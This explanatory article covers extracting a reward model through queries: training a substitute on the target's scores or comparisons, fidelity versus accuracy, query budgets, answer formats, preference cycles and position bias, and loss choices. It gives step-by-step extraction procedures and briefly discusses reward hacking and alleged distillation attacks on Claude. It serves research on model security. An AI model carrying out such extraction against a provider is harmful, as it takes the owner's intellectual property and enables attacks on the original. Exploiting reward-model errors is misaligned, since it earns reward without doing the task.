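# Extracting a reward model through queries: how closely a substitute matches its target as the query budget shrinks

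## What it means to extract a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, with a higher number meaning that it rates the response as better. Companies use reward models to score the text their language models write, then train the language models to make high-scoring text more likely. Extracting a reward model means copying it without access to its weights or training data. Someone submits prompts and responses to it, records the scores, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Each query takes money or time, and a long series of queries may alert the owner, so it matters how closely the copy matches the original when it is trained on only a few scores.

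### From preferences to a score

No one has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. People can usually say which of two answers they like better, though, and developers collect such preference judgements in large numbers: one prompt, two responses, one choice. To turn choices into scores they need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and which *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, describes as widely adopted. Under this assumption the probability of preferring response *a* to response *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

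$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *q* is the prompt, *R* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If *a* scores 2.5 and *b* scores 1.5, the difference is 1 and the probability of preferring *a* is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training works back from the choices to the scores. Write *a*⁺ for the response the person chose and *a*⁻ for the one they rejected. The developer adjusts the model to minimise the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all the pairs:

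$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(q,a^{+}) - R(q,a^{-})\big)$$

When the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction to the model nearly three times as strong. A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points has a loss of only 0.05, so most of the correction during training comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin.

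In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the finished reward model scores the language model's responses in place of people, and an update raises the probability of responses that score well. Mistakes in the reward model therefore affect what the language model learns. *RRM* attributes these mistakes to limited model size, limited training data and a mismatch between the texts the reward model was trained on and the texts it later scores. The language model can learn to exploit them and earn reward without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. An accurate copy of a reward model will also reproduce its mistakes.

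A general-purpose language model can do the same job if its prompt contains grading instructions. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both these prompted judges and reward models as targets for extraction. They note that a judge takes its criteria from the prompt and may explain its verdict, while a reward model learns its criteria from training data and usually returns no explanation. Their named targets include four prompted judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only one dedicated reward model, UniRRM. They know of no earlier study that set out to extract a language model's judging ability, so direct evidence on reward models is thin.

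### The extraction loop

The target is the reward model being queried (security researchers often call it the "victim"). The substitute, or surrogate, is the model that learns from the target's answers. The query budget is the number of answers the extractor may obtain from the target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limits and cost as the usual reasons for a query budget. Extraction by training takes four steps.

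1. Collect prompts, with at least two responses to each. The target need not supply any of this. Prompts can come from a public dataset, and any language model can write the responses.
2. Query the target. Depending on the interface, the answer is a score for one response or a choice between two.
3. Fit the substitute. This is typically a pretrained language model with a single number as its output, and the loss can be the one above, with the target's choices where the human choices stood.
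4. Test the substitute on pairs it has not seen, against the target's choices on the same pairs.

The fourth step gives the pairwise agreement, which is the share of held-out response pairs on which the target and the substitute score the same response higher. If they do so on 900 of 1,000 pairs, the agreement is 90%. A substitute that picked at random would reach about 50%.

A query budget means little unless it states whether each query returns a score or a comparison. If the target returns scores, an extractor can score ten responses to one prompt with ten queries and derive 45 comparisons from them, whereas a target that only compares would need 45 queries for the same set. With prompted judges, the two methods also produce different data. Sun and colleagues report that comparisons derived from scores matched the judges' direct comparisons 88.70% of the time on average. Tuning uses queries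 as well, and Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, recommend including any validation set that the target labels in the budget. By that rule, a substitute that learns from 1,000 comparisons and needs 500 more for tuning has used 1,500.

Extraction can train a copy instead of solving for the target's weights, which is useful because the equations become increasingly hard to set up and solve for deep networks. Solving for the weights works very well for simple linear models, where Zhao and colleagues put the number of queries at one to four per parameter. Even at that rate, a reward model with a billion parameters would take at least a billion queries.

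Researchers who study reward hacking often run the same procedure without calling it extraction. They need a standard against which to measure a flawed reward model, and fresh human judgements are slow and expensive, so they use a large reward model as the "gold" standard to label comparisons, then train a smaller "proxy" on the labels. The gold model is the target, the proxy is the substitute, and the number of labelled comparisons is the query budget. These researchers have an easier task than an outsider does, because they own the gold model, face no limits on how fast they can query it, and can draw test prompts from the same source as the training prompts. They also treat the gold model as correct by definition, which removes the distinction between matching the target and being right, a distinction that matters in other settings.

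### Matching the target and being right

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguished three goals of extraction for image classifiers, and its terms are still used. Accuracy is how often the substitute gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the target's answer, including the target's errors. Functional equivalence means that the two models agree on every possible input. Accuracy is the easiest goal because it does not require reproducing the target's mistakes. For reward models, pairwise agreement is fidelity measured on pairs of responses.

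Suppose people have given their preferences on 100 held-out pairs of responses. The target agrees with them on 80 pairs, and on the other 20 it prefers a longer but worse response. A substitute that reproduces all of the target's choices has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. If further training on human judgements stops the substitute from preferring the longer response on 15 of those 20 pairs and changes nothing else, its accuracy rises to 95%, but its fidelity falls to 85% because it no longer matches the target on those 15 pairs.

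By the same arithmetic, a substitute with 85% fidelity to this target could have any accuracy from 65% to 95%, depending on whether the 15 disagreements fall on pairs the target got right or on pairs it got wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, makes the general point that high test accuracy can coexist with low agreement when the two models generalise differently. The terminology is also inconsistent, since Zhao and colleagues define "extraction accuracy" as success in mimicking the target's predictions, which is fidelity in the older terms.

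A substitute's accuracy and fidelity are close when the target is nearly always right. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With ordinary training, 250 queries gave a substitute with 53.4% accuracy and 53.6% fidelity, and 4,000 queries gave one with 86.5% accuracy and 87.4% fidelity. The two measures differed by less than a point in both cases. There is no reason to expect this of a target that errs often, and human preferences are much less settled than the correct labels for images.

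A further experiment of theirs suggests that this method cannot reach perfect fidelity with any number of queries, because some disagreement comes from the training procedure. They trained models repeatedly on the same data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models agreed on 93.4% of test images. Fixing both sources of randomness, which left only tiny hardware variations, raised agreement to just 93.7%. With neither fixed, agreement on uniformly random inputs was about 60%. The exact ceiling depends on the dataset and the kind of network, so a reward model will have a different one.

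### Why anyone would do it

The right measure of a substitute depends on why someone extracts the model. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, which has an economic motive, from reconnaissance, in which the copy is used to prepare an attack on the original. Someone who wants to understand a closed reward model is in much the same position as the reconnaissance attacker, even if they have no hostile intent. On a local substitute they can run unlimited inputs, compute gradients, and look for features, such as length, that raise the score undeservedly. Some researchers also extract the target's preferences as written rubrics. All of this requires fidelity, because a substitute that is better than the target would not show the faults they are looking for.

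A substitute with high average fidelity may still be inadequate for inspection, which often depends on individual cases. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted classifiers and then generated thousands of slight variants of each substitute by randomly switching off a few of its units. When the task was to predict income from census data, between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one high-fidelity variant. That range overstates the disagreement, because each setting had 5,000 variants and one differing prediction was enough for a person to count. The most deviant variant differed from the reference model on 8% to 10% of people. Even so, an inspector who trains one substitute and uses it to infer how the target judges a particular response could get an answer that reflects chance in the substitute's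 training.

A more ordinary motive is to replace an expensive judge. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response the language model tries out. Scoring a million responses through a paid service means paying for a million calls, while a user who builds a substitute from 2,000 queries pays for only those 2,000 and then runs it on their own machines. This user values fidelity only as a means to good grades, so a substitute that departs from the judge by being right more often is an improvement.

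The same saving gives competitors a reason to extract a reward model. Its developer has paid for the preference data and training, and Sun and colleagues describe the resulting judging ability as valuable intellectual property. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) comes close to a documented case. In this statement of 23 February, the company accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on outputs of Claude, allegedly obtained through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also alleges that DeepSeek gave Claude grading tasks with written criteria that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

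These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. They also don't describe extraction in the sense used here, which would require training a substitute on Claude's grades rather than using the grades directly as a training signal. Anthropic does not report that DeepSeek trained such a substitute. The recorded grades could be used to train one, but their number is unknown. Anthropic's statement gives a figure of more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, but this covers the whole campaign, which also targeted reasoning and the rewriting of politically sensitive answers.

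### What counts as a small budget

Research on extraction developed around image classifiers, and so did its standards for what counts as a large query budget. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. They sort these 47 into four groups by the largest number of queries each one used, with boundaries at 10,000, 100,000 and one million. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries. Budgets in the millions come mainly from attacks that query with artificial images because the attacker has no real ones.

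Real services can set far stricter query limits. The survey cites practitioners whose deployed models allow fewer than 1,000 queries, or fewer than 100, and a monitoring method that can cut off a suspicious client after about 100. Other practitioners reported no limit. Where limits exist, they often fall well inside the lowest of the four bands, which is too wide to show what happens at such small budgets. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) uses finer divisions, at 2,500, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 queries. Every earlier attack in its lowest group relied on the target's original data.

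Query budgets for judges and reward models are even smaller. Sun and colleagues call about 300 queries a low budget and about 2,000 a normal one. Budgets this small are presumably workable in part because the substitute starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great deal about text. The bands for image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how many queries it takes to copy a reward model. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that a raw query count is informative enough and suggest dividing it by the size of the target's training set. By that measure, 2,000 queries to a target trained on 100,000 comparisons would be 0.02 queries per training example, near the bottom of the 0.01 to 1 range they found for most image work.

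A larger budget does not always give a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) varied the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries for four ways of copying a language model's written answers. SeqKD kept its capability throughout, but its fidelity dropped sharply at 10,000 queries. QEDKS preserved fidelity while capability declined. These substitutes write text rather than score it, so the result does not carry over directly to reward models, but it is still a reason not to summarise an extraction by a single budget and a single score. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity.

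## What the target's answers reveal, and what they cannot

An extractor learns about the target only from its answers, so the answer format limits what a substitute can reproduce, however large the query budget. The format depends mostly on the kind of model behind the interface. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that output a number for each response, models that take two responses at once, and language models that write their verdict as text. Some systems use the probability of the verdict word as a score instead of a written verdict.

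One example can illustrate every format. A prompt has four responses, and the target scores A at 2.5, B at 1.5, C at 1.0 and D at −2.0. The extractor cannot see these scores.

### From a bare choice to a number

A hard label is a bare choice between two responses. If the target chooses A over B, the extractor learns that A has the higher score, but not by how much. If there are four responses, labels for all six pairs might give the order A, B, C, D. When the target answers without noise, further comparisons of these responses add no information. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would fit the labels, and so would 100, 1.5, 1.4 and −7. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the hard labels unchanged, and the function can differ from one prompt to the next.

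Some interfaces return slightly more. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes an eight-point scale on which annotators mark how much better one response is than the other, although he notes that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. He also lists the thumbs up or down, which gives a single bit about one response. If a target gave a thumbs up to every score above 1.2, it would approve A and B and reject C and D. The extractor would then know something about the level of the scores, which comparisons cannot reveal.

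A soft label is the probability that the target prefers one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the extractor can invert the formula and recover the gap between the scores:

$$R(q,a) - R(q,b) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.73 for A over B gives a reward gap of 1.0. Gaps add up, so three soft labels (A against B, B against C, C against D) determine all six pairwise gaps among A, B, C and D.

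A reported preference probability gives a less precise estimate of the reward gap when one response is strongly preferred. If the interface rounds to two decimals, a reported 0.50 fixes the gap to within 0.02, but a reported 0.99 fits any gap from 4.2 to 5.3. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example of how such errors spread. Suppose one response beats a second with probability 0.99, and the second beats a third with probability 0.02. The first should then beat the third with probability 0.67. Changing the 0.99 to 0.9999 raises that figure to 0.995, while changing it to 0.9801 lowers it to 0.50.

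An extractor who receives only hard labels can sometimes estimate the probabilities by repeating a question. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that, with unlimited data, comparisons with random errors that follow the logistic formula reveal the size of the differences in reward, while error-free comparisons reveal only the order. The noisy comparisons are more informative because errors become more common as the gap narrows. This holds only if the noise has that form, and estimating the gap precisely takes many queries. After 100 repetitions of an evenly matched pair, the standard error is still 0.05 on the probability, or about 0.2 on the gap. Repeating a question to a deterministic target adds no information. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeated 100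 comparisons in the same order with four language-model judges and no random sampling, and no verdicts changed.

A single full ranking of the four responses contains the same information as all six hard labels. It is not strictly more informative than a soft label, because it shows which response in each pair scores higher but not by how much.

A numerical score reveals the reward itself, up to rounding. Four scores give the extractor the order of the responses, the gaps between them and their level. Rounding can hide much of this information, and a target that reports only whole numbers might return the same score for B and C. With every format, the extractor does not learn the target's scores for responses it has not submitted, so the substitute has to generalise to them.

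### The constant that comparisons leave out

If the target's scores for all four responses rose by 10, every difference would stay the same, and so would every hard label, soft label and ranking. The same is true if each prompt has its own shift. Even perfect soft labels therefore leave an unknown constant *c* for each prompt:

$$R'(q,a) = R(q,a) + c(q)$$

Skalse and colleagues also find an undetermined constant, but theirs is the same for every starting point because their comparisons can pair sequences with different starting points. A reward model normally compares responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have a different constant.

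The target's answers contain enough information for an intended use if all the reward functions that would have produced them always lead to the same result in that use. It then doesn't matter for that use which of these functions is the target's.

Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt passes this test even with hard labels, because any change that preserves the order leaves the same response on top. Comparing average rewards also requires the gaps between scores. A language model that always writes B earns 1.5, while one that writes A half the time and D the other half earns 0.25. A substitute that scored A at 10 and kept the other scores the same would order the responses correctly, but it would give the second language model an average of 4 and rank it first. Soft labels are sufficient for this comparison, because adding a constant to all four scores raises both averages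 equally.

Thresholds do depend on the constant. Suppose a company blocks any response that scores below 0, which in the example is only D. With a substitute whose constant for this prompt is 3, D would score 1 and the company would block nothing, even though the substitute agrees with the target on every pair.

The constant also matters when someone selects the best responses from a pool that spans many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this effect in six open reward models. Each model scored four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and the researchers kept the top 30%. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This preserved the ranking within every prompt but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's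 mean helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original selections had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, and random selection would give 2.83. The experiment did not involve extraction, since each altered model was the original with shifted scores, but a substitute with 100% pairwise agreement could differ from its target in the same way.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to extraction, although the labels came from people. It compared otherwise identical models trained on helpfulness ratings, some with a loss that included each prompt's average rating and others with a loss that used only the differences within a prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on differences ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts were 0.118 points worse. An extractor who has the target's scores and wants to filter data should therefore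 train on the scores themselves, because converting them to comparisons discards each prompt's average score.

### Cycles and presentation order

A judge that reads two responses together, instead of scoring each one separately, may have preferences that no set of scores can represent. For example, it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A scalar substitute would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A) to reproduce these choices, which is impossible, so it gets at least one of the three wrong whatever the query budget.

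Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found such a cycle in the open-weight language model GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Across seven open-weight models and four kinds of question, inconsistencies were generally larger than a single ordering with independent random noise would produce, and they persisted when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed. None of the questions involved grading responses, so the finding shows that language models can have cyclic preferences but not how often judges have them.

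A target's preferences may be cyclic because they combine several consistent orderings. Suppose three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A target that returns the majority preference of this panel has cyclic preferences even though no member does. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings often predicted a language model's choices better than a single ordering.

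Soft labels can lead a substitute to reverse one of the target's preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the target's log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The substitute therefore ranks B above A, because the strong preference for B over C raises B's score. Hard labels from the same target would fit the order A, B, C without error.

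Some judges favor whichever response comes second. *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 794 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second of two summaries in both orders, and one case in which it picked the first both times. A scalar substitute scores each summary separately, without regard to order, so it matches exactly one of the two verdicts on each such pair. Adding a term for position would capture a constant preference for one position, but not a preference that varies from pair to pair.

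These flips are common among judges. Shaik and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a test set for judges, and each of the four judges, all small open models, changed between 31% and 50% of its verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen judges, including larger ones, on 650 questions with six answers each. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent between the two orders on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. When one model wrote all six answers, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.6%. An extractor who samples every response from a single language model is likely to collect these harder pairs.

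Feng and colleagues also calculated the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's choices to fit a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has 15 pairs, each judged in both orders, for a total of 30 verdicts. On the harder set, the average number of changes needed per question was 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. A scalar substitute always produces a consistent ranking, so it could match at most 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 78% of GPT-5-Chat's. Most of the shortfall comes from presentation order. Each pair judged differently in the two orders needs at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and leaves few due to cycles. The judges ran with random sampling, so some of these inconsistencies are noise.

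Cycles do occur in grading, though they are rarer. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

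Answers are mostly inconsistent on close calls. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison of models on political-science tasks, the model JEV changed its choice after a swap on 37% of pairs when it gave that choice a probability below 0.50, and on none of 12,103 pairs when the probability was above 0.95. Its probabilities were less consistent than its choices. When it favored A over B and B over C, it favored A over C 98% of the time, but its preference for A over C was at least as strong as either of the other two, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, only 80% of the time.

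Asking for scores avoids cyclic preferences and effects from the order of the two responses, but the JudgeStealer experiments showed that a prompted judge's scores and comparisons do not always agree. Feng and colleagues found even weaker agreement, with GPT-5-Chat's scores matching its comparisons on 78% of pairs in the easier set and 42% in the harder one. Scores can also depend on the layout of the grading prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies judges that grade by written rubrics, correcting for position effects within the rubric changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

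### Counting queries

Scoring the four responses in the example takes four queries, and the extractor can derive all six comparisons from the scores, as JudgeStealer also does. Asking for every pair takes six queries. Sorting takes at most five: two to compare A with B and C with D, and up to three to merge the two ordered pairs. No method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee fewer than five, because four responses have 24 possible orders and four two-way answers can distinguish only 16. Sorting assumes that the target's preferences contain no cycles, since it infers at least one comparison instead of asking for it.

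| Answer format | Queries for four responses | What the extractor learns | What stays hidden about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 6 for every pair, at most 5 by sorting | Order | Gaps and level |
| Soft label | 3 | Order and gaps | Level |
| Full ranking | 1 | Order | Gaps and level |
| Numerical score | 4 | Order, gaps and level | Nothing |

The table assumes a consistent target, exact answers and, for soft labels, the Bradley–Terry model. Checking for order effects doubles the number of queries needed to compare every pair, from six to twelve.

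With four responses per prompt, a budget of 1,000 queries covers 250 prompts if the target returns scores, 166 if the extractor asks about every pair, and 83 if they ask about every pair in both orders. The 250 scored prompts yield 1,500 comparisons, but neither queries nor comparisons provide a common unit. Many of the 1,500 are redundant (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), so a substitute may learn less from them than from 1,500 comparisons on separate prompts. However, scores also include the level of each response and the size of the gaps between responses, which hard labels lack.

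A comparison also uses more input tokens than a score, because it includes two responses. If the prompt and each response are 500 tokens long, four scores require 4,000 tokens of input and six comparisons require 9,000. A budget stated in scores therefore cannot be compared directly with one stated in comparisons.

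## Training the substitute

Once the extractor knows what kind of answer the target returns and how many answers the query budget allows, training the substitute is mostly ordinary supervised learning.

1. Choose prompts that resemble those on which the substitute will later score responses, and sample at least two responses to each.
2. Query the target until the budget runs out, and record every answer in full.
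3. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets. All the responses and answers for a prompt go with it.
4. Replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that returns a single number.
5. Take a small batch of training pairs, compute the loss, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeat with further batches.
6. Check the loss on the validation pairs at intervals. Stop when it no longer falls, keep the best version, and measure its agreement with the target on the test pairs.

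This version fixes all the queries in advance, although an extractor can also choose later ones in the light of earlier answers.

### Why each step is there

The choice of prompts matters because a substitute learns the target's behaviour only on the kind of text in its training set. *Attackers Can Do Better* measured the equivalent effect for image classifiers by training the same network on three sets of images, each with 45,000 labels from the same target. Fidelity was 95.4% with images from the target's own dataset, 91.8% with real images from a related but harder dataset, and 74.0% with images from a generator. But the substitute trained on generated images matched the target on 97.5% of held-out generated images, so an extractor who tested it only on those would have thought it nearly perfect. Someone who trains and tests a substitute reward model on trivia questions, then uses it to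 score computer code, could overestimate its fidelity in the same way. If the substitute will score the output of a particular language model, that model should also write the training responses.

Dividing the data by prompt prevents the substitute from being tested on responses it was trained on. Suppose the extractor scores four responses to each prompt, derives six comparisons from the scores, and puts a random fifth of all comparisons in the test set. For all but about 1 in 3,000 test pairs, the training set will then contain another pair from the same prompt. If the substitute has learned from training pairs that A beats B and B beats C, it can rank A above C because it has memorized those responses, and its test agreement will overstate how well it does on new prompts.

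A language model converts each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and its original output layer uses the last of these lists to predict the next token. The new output layer instead computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that list, which serves as the score. In most language models the numbers for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so the score has to come from the end of the response to reflect all of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences and reward models trained on it, takes the score from the token that marks the end of the response. The new layer's weights usually start at random, so an untrained substitute ranks pairs of responses no better than chance.

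Training for too long can harm the substitute, because it starts to memorise the training pairs. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes reward models whose performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. The developers therefore made a single pass, or epoch, over about 4 million examples labelled by a group of other reward models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained for eight epochs. The right number depends on the dataset, so the extractor needs validation pairs to choose it, even though these use up part of the query budget.

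### Three losses

The loss determines what the substitute takes from each answer. Write *D* for the difference between the target's scores for two responses, *d* for the substitute's difference on the same pair, and *p* = σ(*D*) for the target's probability of preferring the first response. The three main options are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log \sigma(d)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

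$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = (d - D)^2$$

The hard-label loss is the pairwise logistic loss, written for a pair where the target chose the first response. The soft-label loss is the cross-entropy between the target's probability *p* and the substitute's, and it reduces to the hard-label loss when *p* = 1. Regression requires the target's scores, or soft labels that the extractor has converted into score differences.

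When the target's probability for a pair is 0.6, its score difference is 0.41. For such a pair, the table gives two of the losses at three possible values of the substitute's score difference. The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the substitute's difference grows. Training increases that difference where the slope is negative and decreases it where the slope is positive.

| Substitute's difference | Substitute's probability | Hard-label loss | Slope | Soft-label loss | Slope |
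|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.25 | +0.35 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when the substitute's score difference equals the target's, whereas the hard-label loss keeps falling as the substitute's difference grows. A substitute that scores the first response three points higher has almost no hard-label loss, even though it gives that response a much higher probability than the target does. The hard label would be the same if the target's probability were 0.99, so the substitute can't learn from it that the target scored the two responses almost equally.

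Hard labels also give close pairs too much influence. At the start of training, when the substitute's reward difference is 0, the slope of the hard-label loss is −0.50 whether the target's probability is 0.6 or 0.99. With soft labels, the slopes are −0.10 and −0.49, so the 0.99 pair has about five times as much effect as the 0.6 pair.

The hard-label loss doesn't fix the scale of the scores either. If a substitute orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the size of the score differences depends on when training stops. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the same for two losses designed for graded preferences, and add a penalty that keeps the scores finite.

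Regression differs from cross-entropy mostly on pairs that the target scores far apart. Suppose the target's difference is 5 and the substitute's is 3. These differences give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, so the cross-entropy slope is only −0.04, while the regression slope is −4. Regression therefore suits uses that depend on the size of the differences, such as comparing average rewards. Cross-entropy puts relatively more weight on close pairs, where the substitute is most likely to get the order wrong.

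An extractor who has scores can also move between hard labels and regression by dividing the target's differences by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, the difference of 0.41 becomes a probability of 0.98, which is almost a hard label. At a temperature of 10 it becomes 0.51, and with probabilities this close to one half, cross-entropy behaves much like regression. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) names REBEL, which fits differences in reward, as a popular way to distil a reward model, but REBEL trains a language model to write responses, so its popularity is not evidence about which loss copies a reward model most faithfully.

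Some targets return a grade such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to use grades:

- require a larger score difference for a stronger preference;
- multiply the loss by a larger number for a stronger preference, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* does;
- assign each grade a probability, for example 0.65 to the weakest and 0.95 to the strongest, and use the soft-label loss.

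All three need numbers that someone has to pick by hand. Their own method learns the boundaries between grades during training. They compared six methods on human grades from the HelpSteer2 dataset, using three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the results on RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known better responses. The soft-label loss had the lowest average with two of the starting models and the highest with the third, so a loss's result on one starting model is weak grounds for choosing that loss with another.

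### Whether soft labels make a better copy

In principle, soft labels should help, since they contain all the information in a hard label and more. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 compares the two on a reward model's answers at equal numbers of queries. The 2026 experiments of Afsharrad and colleagues don't test this, because their soft labels were probabilities assigned by hand to human grades, and their main comparison had no plain hard-label version.

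The closest test is slightly older. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a target reward model with 27 billion parameters to label pairs from a public preference dataset, then trained two much smaller models on the labels. The label was the target's probability in one condition and a hard label drawn at random with that probability in another. They repeated each training run five times.

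| Substitute | Labels | Held-out pairs, same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Soft | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Hard | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Soft | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Hard | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On pairs from the same dataset, soft labels improved scores by half a point or less, about as much as scores varied between runs. On RewardBench they improved scores by about five points. But RewardBench measures whether a model picks the right response, so the larger gain is in accuracy on unfamiliar text and may not reflect greater fidelity to the target. When the target could report ties as well as preferences, but not full probabilities, the substitutes still achieved about two thirds of the RewardBench gain with Llama and three quarters with Gemma.

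Drawing hard labels at random puts them at a disadvantage in this test. If the target gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.6, a random label marks the lower-scoring response as better 40% of the time. Averaged over many draws, these labels move the substitute towards the same difference as the soft label does (at a difference of 0, the average slope is 0.6 × −0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, the same as for the soft label), but each one is noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that this noise can raise but never lower a standard measure of how easily a model overfits. The best substitutes in their experiment had a cross-entropy of about 0.57, which a perfect copy would have if the target's probability were 0.74 on every pair. As a rough guess, then, a quarter of the hard labels contradicted the target's ranking. A target that always chose the higher-scoring response would give less noisy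 labels, and soft labels might then improve pairwise agreement by less.

In another of their experiments, with 32,768 training pairs and no ties, the Gemma substitute still ranked about 94% of held-out pairs correctly. But its cross-entropy against the target's probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 a model would get by answering 0.5 for every pair. A substitute trained on hard labels can therefore order responses well but estimate the differences between their scores very badly. When ties made up a quarter of the same number of pairs, the cross-entropy fell to 0.60.

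Results for image classifiers are similar. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists six earlier papers that compared training on labels with training on probabilities, and probabilities produced better substitutes in all six.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, for reward models that judge individual steps of a solution, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones once unreliable labels had been filtered out. The soft labels were rough estimates from eight attempts to complete each solution, and a step in a proof is either correct or not, so a probability between 0 and 1 mostly added noise. In extraction, the goal is to copy the target's probability, so the same problem arises only if the extractor has to estimate that probability by repeating a question a few times.

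### What the starting model contributes

The starting model determines much of the substitute's behavior before the extractor makes any queries. The extractor can start with a general language model, which has been trained on text but not on preferences, or with someone else's reward model, which already scores some responses higher than others.

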